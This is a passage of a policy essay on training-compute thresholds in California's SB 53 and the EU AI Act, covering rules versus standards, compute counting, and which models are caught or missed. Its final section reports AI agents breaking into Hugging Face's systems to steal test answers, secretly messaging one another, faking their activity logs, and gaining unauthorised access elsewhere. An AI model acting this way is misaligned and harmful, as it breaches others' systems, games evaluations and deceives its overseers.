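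Rules and standards also tend to go wrong at different stages. Officials can misread a vague standard, so a law that looks congruent on paper may produce bad results. According to Diver, making the law more transparent may replace these errors of application with errors of specification, where lawmakers draw the line in the wrong place. With a threshold of 10^26, officials who know a model's training compute will seldom misclassify it under the law's terms. Most of the mistakes will come from the legislature's decision to use compute as the test and to set the threshold at that amount.

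### A break-even example

An example with invented figures shows how the costs combine. Suppose a rule costs $15 million more to draft than a standard, mostly for research into where to draw the line, but saves $1.9 million per model in legal advice and adjudication. If the rule and the standard make equally costly mistakes, the rule pays for itself from the eighth model on, when total savings rise from $13.3 million to $15.2 million.

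The rule may also sort models more crudely. Suppose it misclassifies one more model in every ten than the standard would, and each of these mistakes costs society $15 million on average. The added error loss is then $1.5 million per model, which leaves a net saving of only $0.4 million. The general formula is:

break-even number of models = extra drafting cost ÷ (saving per model − added error loss per model)

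With these figures, it gives 15 ÷ 0.4 = 37.5, so the rule pays only from 38 models. The result is very sensitive to the error loss:

| Added error loss per model | Net saving per model | Models needed to recover the drafting cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9 million | 8 |
| $1 million | $0.9 million | 17 |
| $1.5 million | $0.4 million | 38 |
| $1.8 million | $0.1 million | 150 |
| $1.9 million or more | None | The rule never pays |

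In the last row, regulating more models doesn't strengthen the case for a rule. If the added loss is above $1.9 million, each new model makes the rule more expensive relative to the standard. The frequency argument therefore holds only if the rule is cheaper in the individual case, once the cost of its mistakes is included.

Even a very small chance of a very large disaster can push the loss over this limit. Suppose each model carries a 1 in 5,000 chance that the rule will miss a danger the standard would have caught, causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is then $2 million per model, and the rule is never worth adopting, however many models it covers. If the chance were 1 in 50,000, the expected loss would be $200,000 per model, and the rule would be worth adopting once it covered at least nine models. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities for AI models with much confidence,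 so the calculation can't settle a disagreement over which figure is right.

The cost of drafting a rule can be spread only over the models that developers train before lawmakers change it. If ten models a year come under the law and the legislature has to redo its research every three years, each version applies to 30 models. That is more than enough if the rule breaks even at eight models, but too few if it breaks even at 38.

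Drafting can also be much cheaper than the example assumes. New York and Illinois adopted the figure that California was already using, and the federal government had used it before any of them. Copying a number costs almost nothing, so by the formula the rule is worth adopting from about the first model, provided that the added error loss is less than the saving. But most of the extra drafting cost was meant to pay for research. A legislature that copies a number without checking whether it suits the law's purpose saves this money, but may lose more through mistakes.

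Drafting a law also requires legislators to agree on its wording. Diver expects legislatures and other large bodies to prefer vague wording, because members with different values can all support a ban on "unreasonable" risks while disagreeing about which risks those are. The American state laws instead used an exact figure, possibly because the earlier executive order had already given legislators a number to agree on. Few of them probably had strong views about 10^26 operations, but they would have found it much harder to agree on how much risk of mass death to accept.

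### How frontier AI fits the economic account

Few models pass the higher thresholds, and they differ in what they can do, how their developers release them and who uses them, so the frequency argument favours a standard. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about safety requirements for frontier AI. They recommend that lawmakers begin mainly with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep systems safe and secure, while regulators and outside experts supervise developers closely. They argue that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are still new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. As knowledge improves, they think the law should probably become more rule-based.

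These recommendations concern what developers must do, not which developers the law covers. A company can start hiring security staff if it knows it must keep its model secure, even when the exact requirements are vague, but it may hire nobody if it doesn't know whether the duty applies to it. Lawmakers can therefore accept the case for flexible duties and still use a numerical threshold to decide who has them.

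Counting only the regulated models also understates how often people need to know whether a law applies, because developers unsure of their status have to find out even if they turn out to be exempt. Suppose 2,000 developers well below the threshold would each have spent $10,000 on advice under a standard. A compute threshold they can check themselves would save them $20 million in total, more than the extra drafting cost in the example. The real saving is probably smaller, because a hobbyist doesn't need a lawyer to know that a tiny model is far from the most advanced. The threshold is most useful to companies whose models a regulator might plausibly consider dangerous.

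Timing gives a stronger economic reason for using a numerical threshold, since a developer knows its planned compute before it pays for training. If the law instead covers models with certain dangerous capabilities, even an excellent lawyer can only guess whether the planned model will qualify, because the relevant facts don't exist yet. Kaplow's cost of learning the law usually means the price of advice, but in this case advice can't fully answer the question until training ends.

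Advance knowledge matters more when it would change what the developer does. If the duties cost $1 million and the training run costs $70 million, the developer will probably go ahead either way, so knowing early changes little. It would matter far more if the law required strong protection against theft during training, or a long delay before release. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty, and say that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if this or their other assumptions are wrong. The assumption is easier to accept for a company with billions of dollars in revenue than for a start-up raising money for its first large model.

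Diver argues that transparent rules are especially useful against violations that people can hide easily, because clear wording leaves an offender less room for excuses. They also help when an agency has a huge caseload or many scattered inspectors whom it can't supervise closely. A regulator of frontier models would have few cases and could assign specialists to each one, so it has less need of a bright line to manage its caseload or supervise its staff. When misclassifying a case would have very serious consequences, Diver expects rational policymakers to prefer flexible or intricate formulas. Misclassifying a dangerous frontier model could have such consequences.

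Deciding whether a model belongs in a regulated class also resembles a licensing decision, since the model's developer may have to meet extra duties for years. Licensing decisions are often infrequent, involve large stakes and depend on predictions about future conduct, so Diver expects lawmakers to care more about congruence and less about transparency when they write licensing laws. Kaplow adds that when a decision governs future behaviour, accuracy matters more and people's ability to predict the decision matters less. The comparison works best if the regulator decides before training begins, because afterwards the developer has already paid for the training.

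The small number of models is thus a weaker objection to a compute threshold than it first appears, because a number is easy to copy and many developers outside the class can use it too. The possible size of the mistakes is a more serious objection. If the threshold determines only who has to file a short report, a mistake about a harmless model may cost a few thousand dollars. But a single mistake could outweigh all the savings on legal advice if the threshold also determines whether anyone examines a dangerous model.

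### Rules as limits on officials

People also value rules because they limit what officials can do. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer describes a rule as an entrenched generalisation. A restaurant owner who doesn't want customers to be annoyed might ban dogs. The ban generalises from the fact that dogs often annoy people, so it keeps out a quiet dog and lets in a noisy child. If the owner lets in every dog that seems quiet, the ban is only a rule of thumb. It becomes entrenched when the owner follows it even when it doesn't serve its purpose.

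California's compute threshold is firmly entrenched in this sense, because officials have to apply it even to a model that everyone agrees is harmless. The EU's threshold is less entrenched, because a developer can ask the Commission to consider factors other than training compute.

Schauer's defence of following a rule even where its generalisation clearly fails is largely about power. Officials may be biased, hurried or badly informed, and if they are free to depart from a rule whenever it seems mistaken, they will sometimes do so wrongly. An ideal judge might do better without the rule, but lawmakers have to compare the rule's mistakes with those that real officials would make.

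This argument has some force for frontier AI because there are so few leading developers that a decision about "the most dangerous models" could easily become a decision about one well-known company. Under California's definition, an attorney general can't declare a disliked company's model of 5 × 10^25 operations a frontier model or excuse a favoured company's model of 2 × 10^26. The European Commission has more freedom to correct mistakes in both directions, and therefore more opportunity to show favour or hostility.

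The compute threshold restrains officials only when they decide which models the law covers. They still choose which companies to investigate, and many of the duties use standards, such as California's reference to "foreseeable and material" risks, so a hostile official can still target a company above the threshold. Schauer's argument also assumes that the people who wrote the rule were better placed to decide than the officials who apply it. But a legislator choosing a number in 2025 knew less about the models of 2027 than a competent regulator will know when they appear. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise, but still think they are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules. A government's lack of expertise can therefore be a reason to distrust its numbers as well as its case-by-case judgements.

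### Equal treatment, accountability and responsibility

Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (1976) draws mainly on contract law to examine why people disagree about rules and standards. For example, a minimum age for making binding contracts restrains judges and lets people plan, but it also excludes some mature teenagers and includes some immature adults. Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), a study of the US Supreme Court, found that both sides appeal to many of the same values. Supporters of rules say fairness requires the same result for everyone in the same formal category, while supporters of standards say it requires the same result for people whose situations are alike in the ways that matter.

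Both ideas of fairness apply to a compute threshold. If two companies each train a foundation model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, California puts both models in the same class, regardless of which company has better lawyers or more friends in government. But if one of them used outdated methods, its model could be weaker than a rival's trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and California would class only the weaker one as a frontier model. This example supports Schauer, who denies that treating like cases alike is a good argument for rules, because a rule has to ignore some real differences and so treats unlike cases alike. A compute threshold protects developers from favouritism, but it does not ensure that equally dangerous models receive equal treatment.

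The accountability argument for rules is that a legislature that votes for a number makes its decision in public, so voters know whom to blame if the number proves too high. A legislature that tells a regulator to control "dangerous" models can take credit for acting while leaving the unpopular decisions to the regulator. The argument is weaker for compute than for a speed limit, because drivers understand what 55 miles an hour means but few voters know what 10^26 operations can produce. Legislators can therefore vote for the figure without saying how much risk they will accept.

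A standard can also make people take more responsibility for their decisions. Kennedy connects rules with an ideal of self-reliance, in which people may pursue their own interests up to a known limit, and standards with an ideal in which people owe more consideration to others. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and finds that it is unexpectedly good at helping people design weapons. Under SB 53, the model is not a frontier model, so the developer could do nothing about this finding without breaking that law. A duty to guard against serious dangers, regardless of compute, would require the developer to act. Kennedy thought that arguments about legal form reflect a deeper disagreement about what people owe one another, which the form of a law could not settle.

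The same point applies to officials. Sullivan reports the argument that a judge applying a standard has to take responsibility for the result, while a judge applying a rule can blame the rule. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations contributed to a disaster, California's officials could truthfully say that the law gave them no power to classify it as a frontier model. The European Commission could not say the same of an equally advanced general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, because it can designate such models below the EU's threshold. It would have to explain why it had not done so.

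## How much certainty does the cutoff give before a training run?

Developers can estimate training compute before a run but can test a model's capabilities only afterwards. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, they can therefore predict early on whether a compute-based definition will cover them. The estimate improves in stages. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give an approximate timeline:

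| Stage | Timing | Certainty about total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Very low |
| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Low |
| Running small-scale experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Moderate |
| Committing the chips and fixing the plan | Up to 2 weeks before | High |
| Finishing the run | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | Complete |

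The closer a developer expects to come to the threshold, the more accurate its estimate of training compute has to be. A company planning a run of 10^24 operations a year in advance could underestimate by a factor of 50 and still stay below California's threshold of 10^26. A company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 may not be confident of staying below it until shortly before training begins.

Developers can partly predict a model's capabilities before training it. They train small models and extrapolate from the results, and the European Commission accepts forecast test scores from a developer that disputes its model's classification. But Erben and colleagues report that although compute helps predict average performance across many tasks, it is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. A lawmaker worried about weapons needs to know about performance on particular tasks, which is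 harder to forecast than the average.

Under California's SB 53, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the act's definitions. The department must consider to what extent people can tell, before they begin to train or deploy a model, whether a definition covers them. It must also consider how complex that decision is and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. The department should aim for earlier and simpler determinations "if possible", and for definitions that outsiders can verify.

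All three criteria favour rules over standards, but they can conflict. SB 53's test of what a developer "intends to use" gives the developer an early answer, but outsiders can't easily verify an intention. They could more easily check the total compute used once training is finished, but that would be too late for planning.

Under SB 53, the heavier duties depend on both training compute and whether the company's revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that starts training in October and plans a release in February may not yet know whether its revenue for the year will pass that threshold.

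### What counts toward the total

A developer has to know which operations count before it can compare a training run with the threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" to an earlier foundation model, but it gives no method for estimating the total and no margin of error.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) have an annex on counting. As a general rule, developers should include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The annex then lists examples of what to include and what to leave out:

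| Use of compute | Commission's guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating training data that the developer keeps private | Counts | Not specified |
| Generating data that anyone can access | Need not count | Not specified |
| Research that only teaches the developer's staff something | Need not count | Not specified |
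| Testing the model for dangers or performance | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training a separate model to score answers | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one is distilled | Need not count | Not specified |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses | Counts | Probably counts |

Synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model, can add a lot to the compute total. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including examples the developer rejects. If a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose a company uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations on its original run and another 25% of that amount to generate data. The total is about 1.06 × 10^26, but California's text doesn't specify which of the two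 figures to compare with 10^26.

Failed runs raise a similar problem. The Commission lets developers leave out experiments that help only through what people learn from them, and failed attempts to generate data if the results are discarded. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, would also exclude discarded versions of a model. But if a developer trains five versions and releases the best, the other four helped it make that choice, much as the 90 rejected solutions did. The Commission's reason for counting rejected data could therefore support counting the rejected models too, though its reason for excluding experiments supports excluding them.

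A run can also go wrong partway through, and the developer then resumes from a saved copy, losing the work done since that copy was saved. If the law excludes the lost work, a developer that estimates compute from the number of chips and hours would have to subtract it. In California, someone could argue that the lost work was still part of the "original training run".

Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model, a separate model that scores the main model's answers. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute for training the reward model but don't list the compute for running it, which may involve scoring millions of answers. Their general rule suggests that running the reward model counts, because the scores improve the main model, but a developer has to infer this.

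These gaps mattered less when the original run used nearly all the compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team in 2025, estimates that the original run accounted for 90% to 99% of the total when the EU drafted the AI Act. The disputed items could then affect only models already close to a threshold. Since then, developers have used much more compute for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high case in which generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the compute budget for the original run.

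The EU counts compute differently for its two thresholds, so the same model can have two totals. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer adds up the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including private data generation. For the 10^23 threshold, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, the developer counts only operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters.

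### The margin of error

The Commission's guidelines allow any estimation method that, in the developer's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The developer must record its method and assumptions. The margin is meant to allow for the difficulty of estimating before training is complete.

The Act's presumption depends on the compute a developer actually uses, so the 30% margin for estimates doesn't raise the threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may use 1.17 × 10^25, in which case its model exceeds the threshold even though its estimate can be acceptable under the guidelines. If an estimate is only known to be accurate to within 30%, the true total could be on either side of 10^25 for any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

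The same uncertainty around California's threshold would cover estimates from about 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. SB 53 excuses false statements about catastrophic risk if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but has no similar allowance for miscounting compute. The Frontier Model Forum recommends accepting approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. A 5% margin would narrow the uncertain range considerably, but it is an industry recommendation with no legal force in California.

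### Building on another company's model

Many companies adapt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The EU's one-third guideline compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original run, while California appears to add the two together.

The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 2.5 × 10^25. The addition is 31% of the original, so the second company would usually not become the provider under the EU's guidelines. But the combined total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

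In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) writes that SB 53 seems to require companies that fine-tune a model to count the compute used to train the original. On that reading, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service, if the total were high enough. But leaving out the original compute would let companies build highly capable products on open-weight models without coming under the law. As a compromise, Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting the class of frontier developers to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would still leave uncertainty, because someone would have to decide what counts as "substantial".

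The act's wording also gives the second company a counterargument, because a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The second company used only 2.5 × 10^25 operations itself, so it could argue that it is not a frontier developer even though the modified model is a frontier model. The first company, which stopped at 8 × 10^25, could make the same argument, and the frontier model would then have no frontier developer. A court might reject this reading because it would defeat much of the purpose of counting modifications, but the text does not rule it out.

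*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published more than a year after SB 53 became law, still lists which companies the policy should cover as one of the choices California has to make.

### When a developer must notify the EU

The two-week deadline for notification can start before a model crosses the EU threshold, because under the European Commission's text of Article 52 it can run from when "it becomes known that" the threshold "will be met". For a large model, the duty to notify will usually arise before training starts.

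Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate a model's total training compute before the main run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, their notification should give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they worked it out. If the estimate is lower, they should keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, including after release, in case the total later passes the threshold.

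The word "known" leaves some room for judgement. For example, a developer might plan an original run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and intend to add 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning only if the first results are good. It knows that the total would cross the threshold, but not whether it will go ahead with the second stage. The guidelines suggest that it may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that crossing the threshold is reasonably likely. This trigger is earlier and less exact than knowledge in the ordinary sense, so careful lawyers could disagree about when it applies.

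Erben and colleagues recommend notification once a developer has committed its chips and fixed its training plan, because by then it can estimate the run's compute reliably but has not yet used most of it. They also ask regulators to define what counts as reasonable certainty. Their proposal works best for a run with a clear start and finish. If a company keeps updating one model indefinitely, they suggest requiring notification when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

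### One run under two laws

A hypothetical developer plans an original training run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model it will sell in both the EU and California. After the run, it decides to add 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26. For now, every operation is assumed to count.

| Point in the project | Total so far | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
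| Plan fixed | 0 | The developer must notify the Commission | Not a frontier model |
| One-eighth of the way through the first run | 10^25 | Beyond this point, the presumption of high impact capabilities applies | Not a frontier model |
| End of the first run | 8 × 10^25 | Presumption still applies | Not a frontier model |
| Two-thirds of the way through the addition | 10^26 | Presumption still applies | Beyond this point, it is a frontier model |
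| End of the addition | 1.1 × 10^26 | Presumption still applies | Frontier model |

In the EU, the developer can tell from the beginning that it will have to notify. The planned compute is eight times the threshold of 10^25, and even if the true total were 30% lower, it would be 5.6 × 10^25. At a steady pace, a 96-day run would pass the threshold on day 12. The later addition doesn't create a new model in the EU, because the guidelines treat everything the same developer does after the main run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle.

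The addition could still matter if the Commission had earlier accepted arguments that the model did not belong in the systemic-risk class. The developer would have to notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision changed substantially. A large amount of reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities could well be such a change.

In California, whether a company counts as a frontier developer depends partly on what it intended. If it planned the additional training from the start, it became a frontier developer when it began the first run, because it had started training a model and intended to pass 10^26 operations. If it decided on the additional training only after the first run, it was not a frontier developer during that run. Two companies could therefore do identical training on identical dates and have different legal statuses for several months. An internal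 budget or email might be the best evidence of what a company intended.

If the developer released the model after the first run and later replaced it with the version that had further training, California would require a transparency report only for the second release, published before or at the same time as that release. If the developer had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, the report would also have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to avoid surprises could prepare for these duties before the first run, but it might pay for compliance it did not need.

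The California result is less certain if some of the extra operations may not count. Suppose half of the addition, 1.5 × 10^25 operations, was used to train a reward model. The EU's guidelines would exclude those operations, leaving a total of 9.5 × 10^25. If California did the same, the model would not become a frontier model. Even excluding a third of the addition would have this effect, because the total would be exactly 10^26 and the law covers only models above that figure. The model's EU status would not change, because the first run alone is far above 10^25.

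The case also changes if a different company does the reinforcement learning. That training uses 37.5% as much compute as the original model did, so under the EU's guidelines the second company would probably become a provider of a model with systemic risk and have to notify the Commission itself. In California, its status would depend on whether it could count only its own 3 × 10^25 operations.

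### What outsiders can tell

A developer can settle many of these questions from its own records, but most other people can't see them. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen. A company fine-tuning Qwen may therefore be unable to calculate its total under SB 53, and a regulator would have the same difficulty. The EU's guidelines provide a fallback figure for such cases.

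Outside estimates leave many models unclassified. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI, which tracks AI models, had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that were possibly above it. The uncertain models made up almost two-fifths of the total. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had to rely on outside analysts' estimates when it reported that only a few models were above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

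Even a good outside estimate may measure something different from the legal total. Epoch AI normally leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, while the EU counts it if the data are private. Epoch AI could therefore correctly estimate 9 × 10^24 FLOP by its own method for a model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP by the Commission's method.

Regulators can know more than the public about a model's compute. A developer that notifies the Commission must provide its compute figure. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public can learn a model's status without learning its exact compute. The EU's AI Office can also demand information. It sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

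California doesn't require transparency reports to include training compute. If a company publishes no report for a new model, outsiders can't tell whether the model is below the threshold or the company is breaking the law. Employees may know, and SB 53 protects certain staff who report violations to the attorney general. But these protections bind only frontier developers, so an employee who suspects that the company has wrongly decided it isn't one can't be sure of being protected.

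The state's review of its definitions faces the same lack of information. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until June 2026 but told contributors not to include confidential or proprietary information. This would prevent many companies from giving the exact compute of a model near the threshold.

Checking a developer's figure is possible in principle but hard to do precisely. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate based on chips and running time with one based on the model's parameters and data, and treating a difference of more than tenfold as a sign that the developer may have broken the rules. This could expose a company that reported 10^25 operations after using 2 × 10^26, but not one that reported 9 × 10^25 after using 1.1 × 10^26, even though that difference decides the model's status in California.

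Cloud companies' records would be better evidence, but Erben and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the legal authority to obtain them. If a developer owns its chips, there may be no outside cloud company to ask. Erben and colleagues also suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but a model could do so because its developer used better methods.

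Even full access to a company's records would not always settle a model's status. An auditor in California might find that a company used 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 1.5 × 10^25 to train the reward model that scored its answers, but would still have to decide whether the second amount counts toward the threshold. SB 53 sets the threshold in advance but leaves this question for a court or regulator to answer afterwards, which makes this part of the compute test a standard in Kaplow's terms.

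## Which models does the cutoff catch or miss by mistake?

A developer can count every operation correctly and still end up with a model in the wrong class. But whether the class is wrong depends on which models lawmakers wanted in it. A speed limit of 55 is meant to prevent dangerous driving, so it catches an alert driver speeding on an empty road by mistake. Catching that driver would be correct if the limit were meant to save fuel.

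### Mistakes depend on the purpose

Lawmakers regulate frontier AI for several purposes. The EU wants to cover models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. California's definition of catastrophic risk suggests a concern with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. Lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early or leave people unprotected if they wait, so the law makes companies disclose what they know about risks. To generate useful evidence, it should cover the models that people understand least.

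Three hypothetical models show how the verdict on California's threshold changes with the purpose:

| Model | Cover the most advanced models | Cover dangerous abilities | Learn about poorly understood models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, a new leader in mathematics and writing, no dangerous abilities | Rightly caught | Wrongly caught | Rightly caught |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, outdated methods, weak and well studied | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught |
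| 3 × 10^25 operations, average overall, unexpectedly good at hacking | Rightly missed | Wrongly missed | Wrongly missed |

The developer of the new leading model in mathematics could complain that the law burdens a harmless model. But nobody would know the model was harmless without testing it, and lawmakers would learn something about large models in general from the results.

SB 53 misses some models because of a political bargain. A California State Assembly committee's analysis lists changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including leaving out foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Legislators may have thought a narrower law was better than none, but leaving out a dangerous model below the threshold is still a mistake when judged by the law's purpose.

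### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 by June 2025. Far fewer were above 10^26. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, which means the number would nearly double each year in between. "Notable" models are those that Epoch AI considers important, for example because they advanced the state of the art or have many users.

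The Center for Data Innovation objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. It warns that this would impose a "compliance tax" on developers of harmless models and blur the distinction between frontier models and other capable systems.

Whether 200 models is too many depends on the law's purpose. If all 200 could help a novice make a biological weapon, a law against that danger should cover them all. If lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, most of the 200 would be included by mistake, since only a few can be among the most advanced at any time. If the law is meant to produce evidence, officials would probably learn less from the 200th model than from the tenth, and studying it would leave less time for the others. An official who needed two weeks per model would take a little over a year to study 30 models and nearly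 eight years to study 200.

The projection also depends on outside estimates, because the leading companies usually keep their training compute secret. In December 2026, one of these companies disclosed that outside estimates had been too high.

### Advanced models below California's threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on its policies for scaling AI safely, said on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less. McCandlish said the models below 10^26 FLOP included some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported the statement the next day in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

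*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification by McCandlish that the figure includes training after the main run, such as reinforcement learning. California's threshold also counts this later training, so some of the models might still have crossed it even if Anthropic's totals had covered only the original runs. It remains unclear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

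California's threshold therefore misses several of the most advanced models, which is a mistake if lawmakers want to cover them. It also covers some weaker models while excluding stronger ones. Grok 3 took more than 10^26 operations to train, so it fits the definition of a frontier model, though by the end of 2026 it was almost two years old and far behind the leading models. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 with 8 × 10^25 training operations would not fit the definition.

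If Anthropic has other models above the threshold, it would still be a frontier developer and would have to keep a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, and an incident report only if the incident involves a frontier model. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model below the threshold without having to produce either report for it.

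McCandlish gave no totals for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below California's threshold of 10^26 operations and that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above it. Nesov previously guessed that developing an Opus 4 model began with a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, but now considers about a quarter of that plausible. This revision moves the model from three times the threshold to below it, so an informed outsider can be wrong about a model's legal status.

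Anthropic already wanted a lower threshold. McCandlish said the company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. Anthropic expects such a change to affect it more than most of its rivals because it believes it trains models more efficiently. The disclosure supports lowering the threshold, but without compute totals nobody outside the company can tell how far it needs to fall. If the leading Claude models each took at least 5 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 4 × 10^25 would catch them while catching fewer ordinary models than 10^25 would.

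### The dispute over a threshold of 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has campaigned against the lower figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of his 17 October post about a draft bill then circulating in Congress, which treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had drafted the bill and that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

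Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that the proposed threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He said small companies would have to pay for safeguards designed for much more capable systems, while the largest laboratories could easily afford them and would gain an advantage.

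McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the first part of this argument. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold of 10^25. Sacks's ratio of 100 may be right for the largest training runs, but it is too high for the frontier as a whole.

The concern about small companies is better supported. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore cover many companies that could never pay for a run of 10^27, unless the law also had a test of company size.

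Anthropic's recommendation has such a limit, because it concerns models from large developers. With California's revenue threshold of $500 million, a start-up with $40 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and not count as a large developer. If it later grew past the threshold, it would face the heavier duties, as Sacks's word "eventually" suggests, but by then it could better afford them.

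This answer works only if the size test applies to all the duties that worry Sacks. If Congress copied SB 53's structure with a threshold of 10^25 operations, many more small companies would have to publish short transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, though they would not have to write a full safety plan.

A test of developer size also doesn't distinguish weak models from strong ones. Suppose a supermarket chain with revenue of $20 billion trains a customer-service model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The chain is large and the model is above the proposed threshold, so both conditions are met even if the model is years behind the frontier. Limiting the law to large developers would protect start-ups from being covered by mistake, but not large companies like this one.

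### The incidents outside SB 53

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, while trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, reports that the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, left secret messages for one another on a message board and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

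Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not require anyone to report any of these events to the state.

SB 53 requires a company to report an event only if it involves a frontier model and fits the law's definition of a "critical safety incident".

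McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, which could refer to either test. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That explanation is about the kind of incident, not the size of the model.

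The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it includes unauthorised access to a model or changes to it, but the final act counts these only if they lead to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An analysis for the California Legislature describes the reporting duty as applying to incidents that "have materialized". The Hugging Face attack fits none of these categories because the agents compromised servers but injured nobody.

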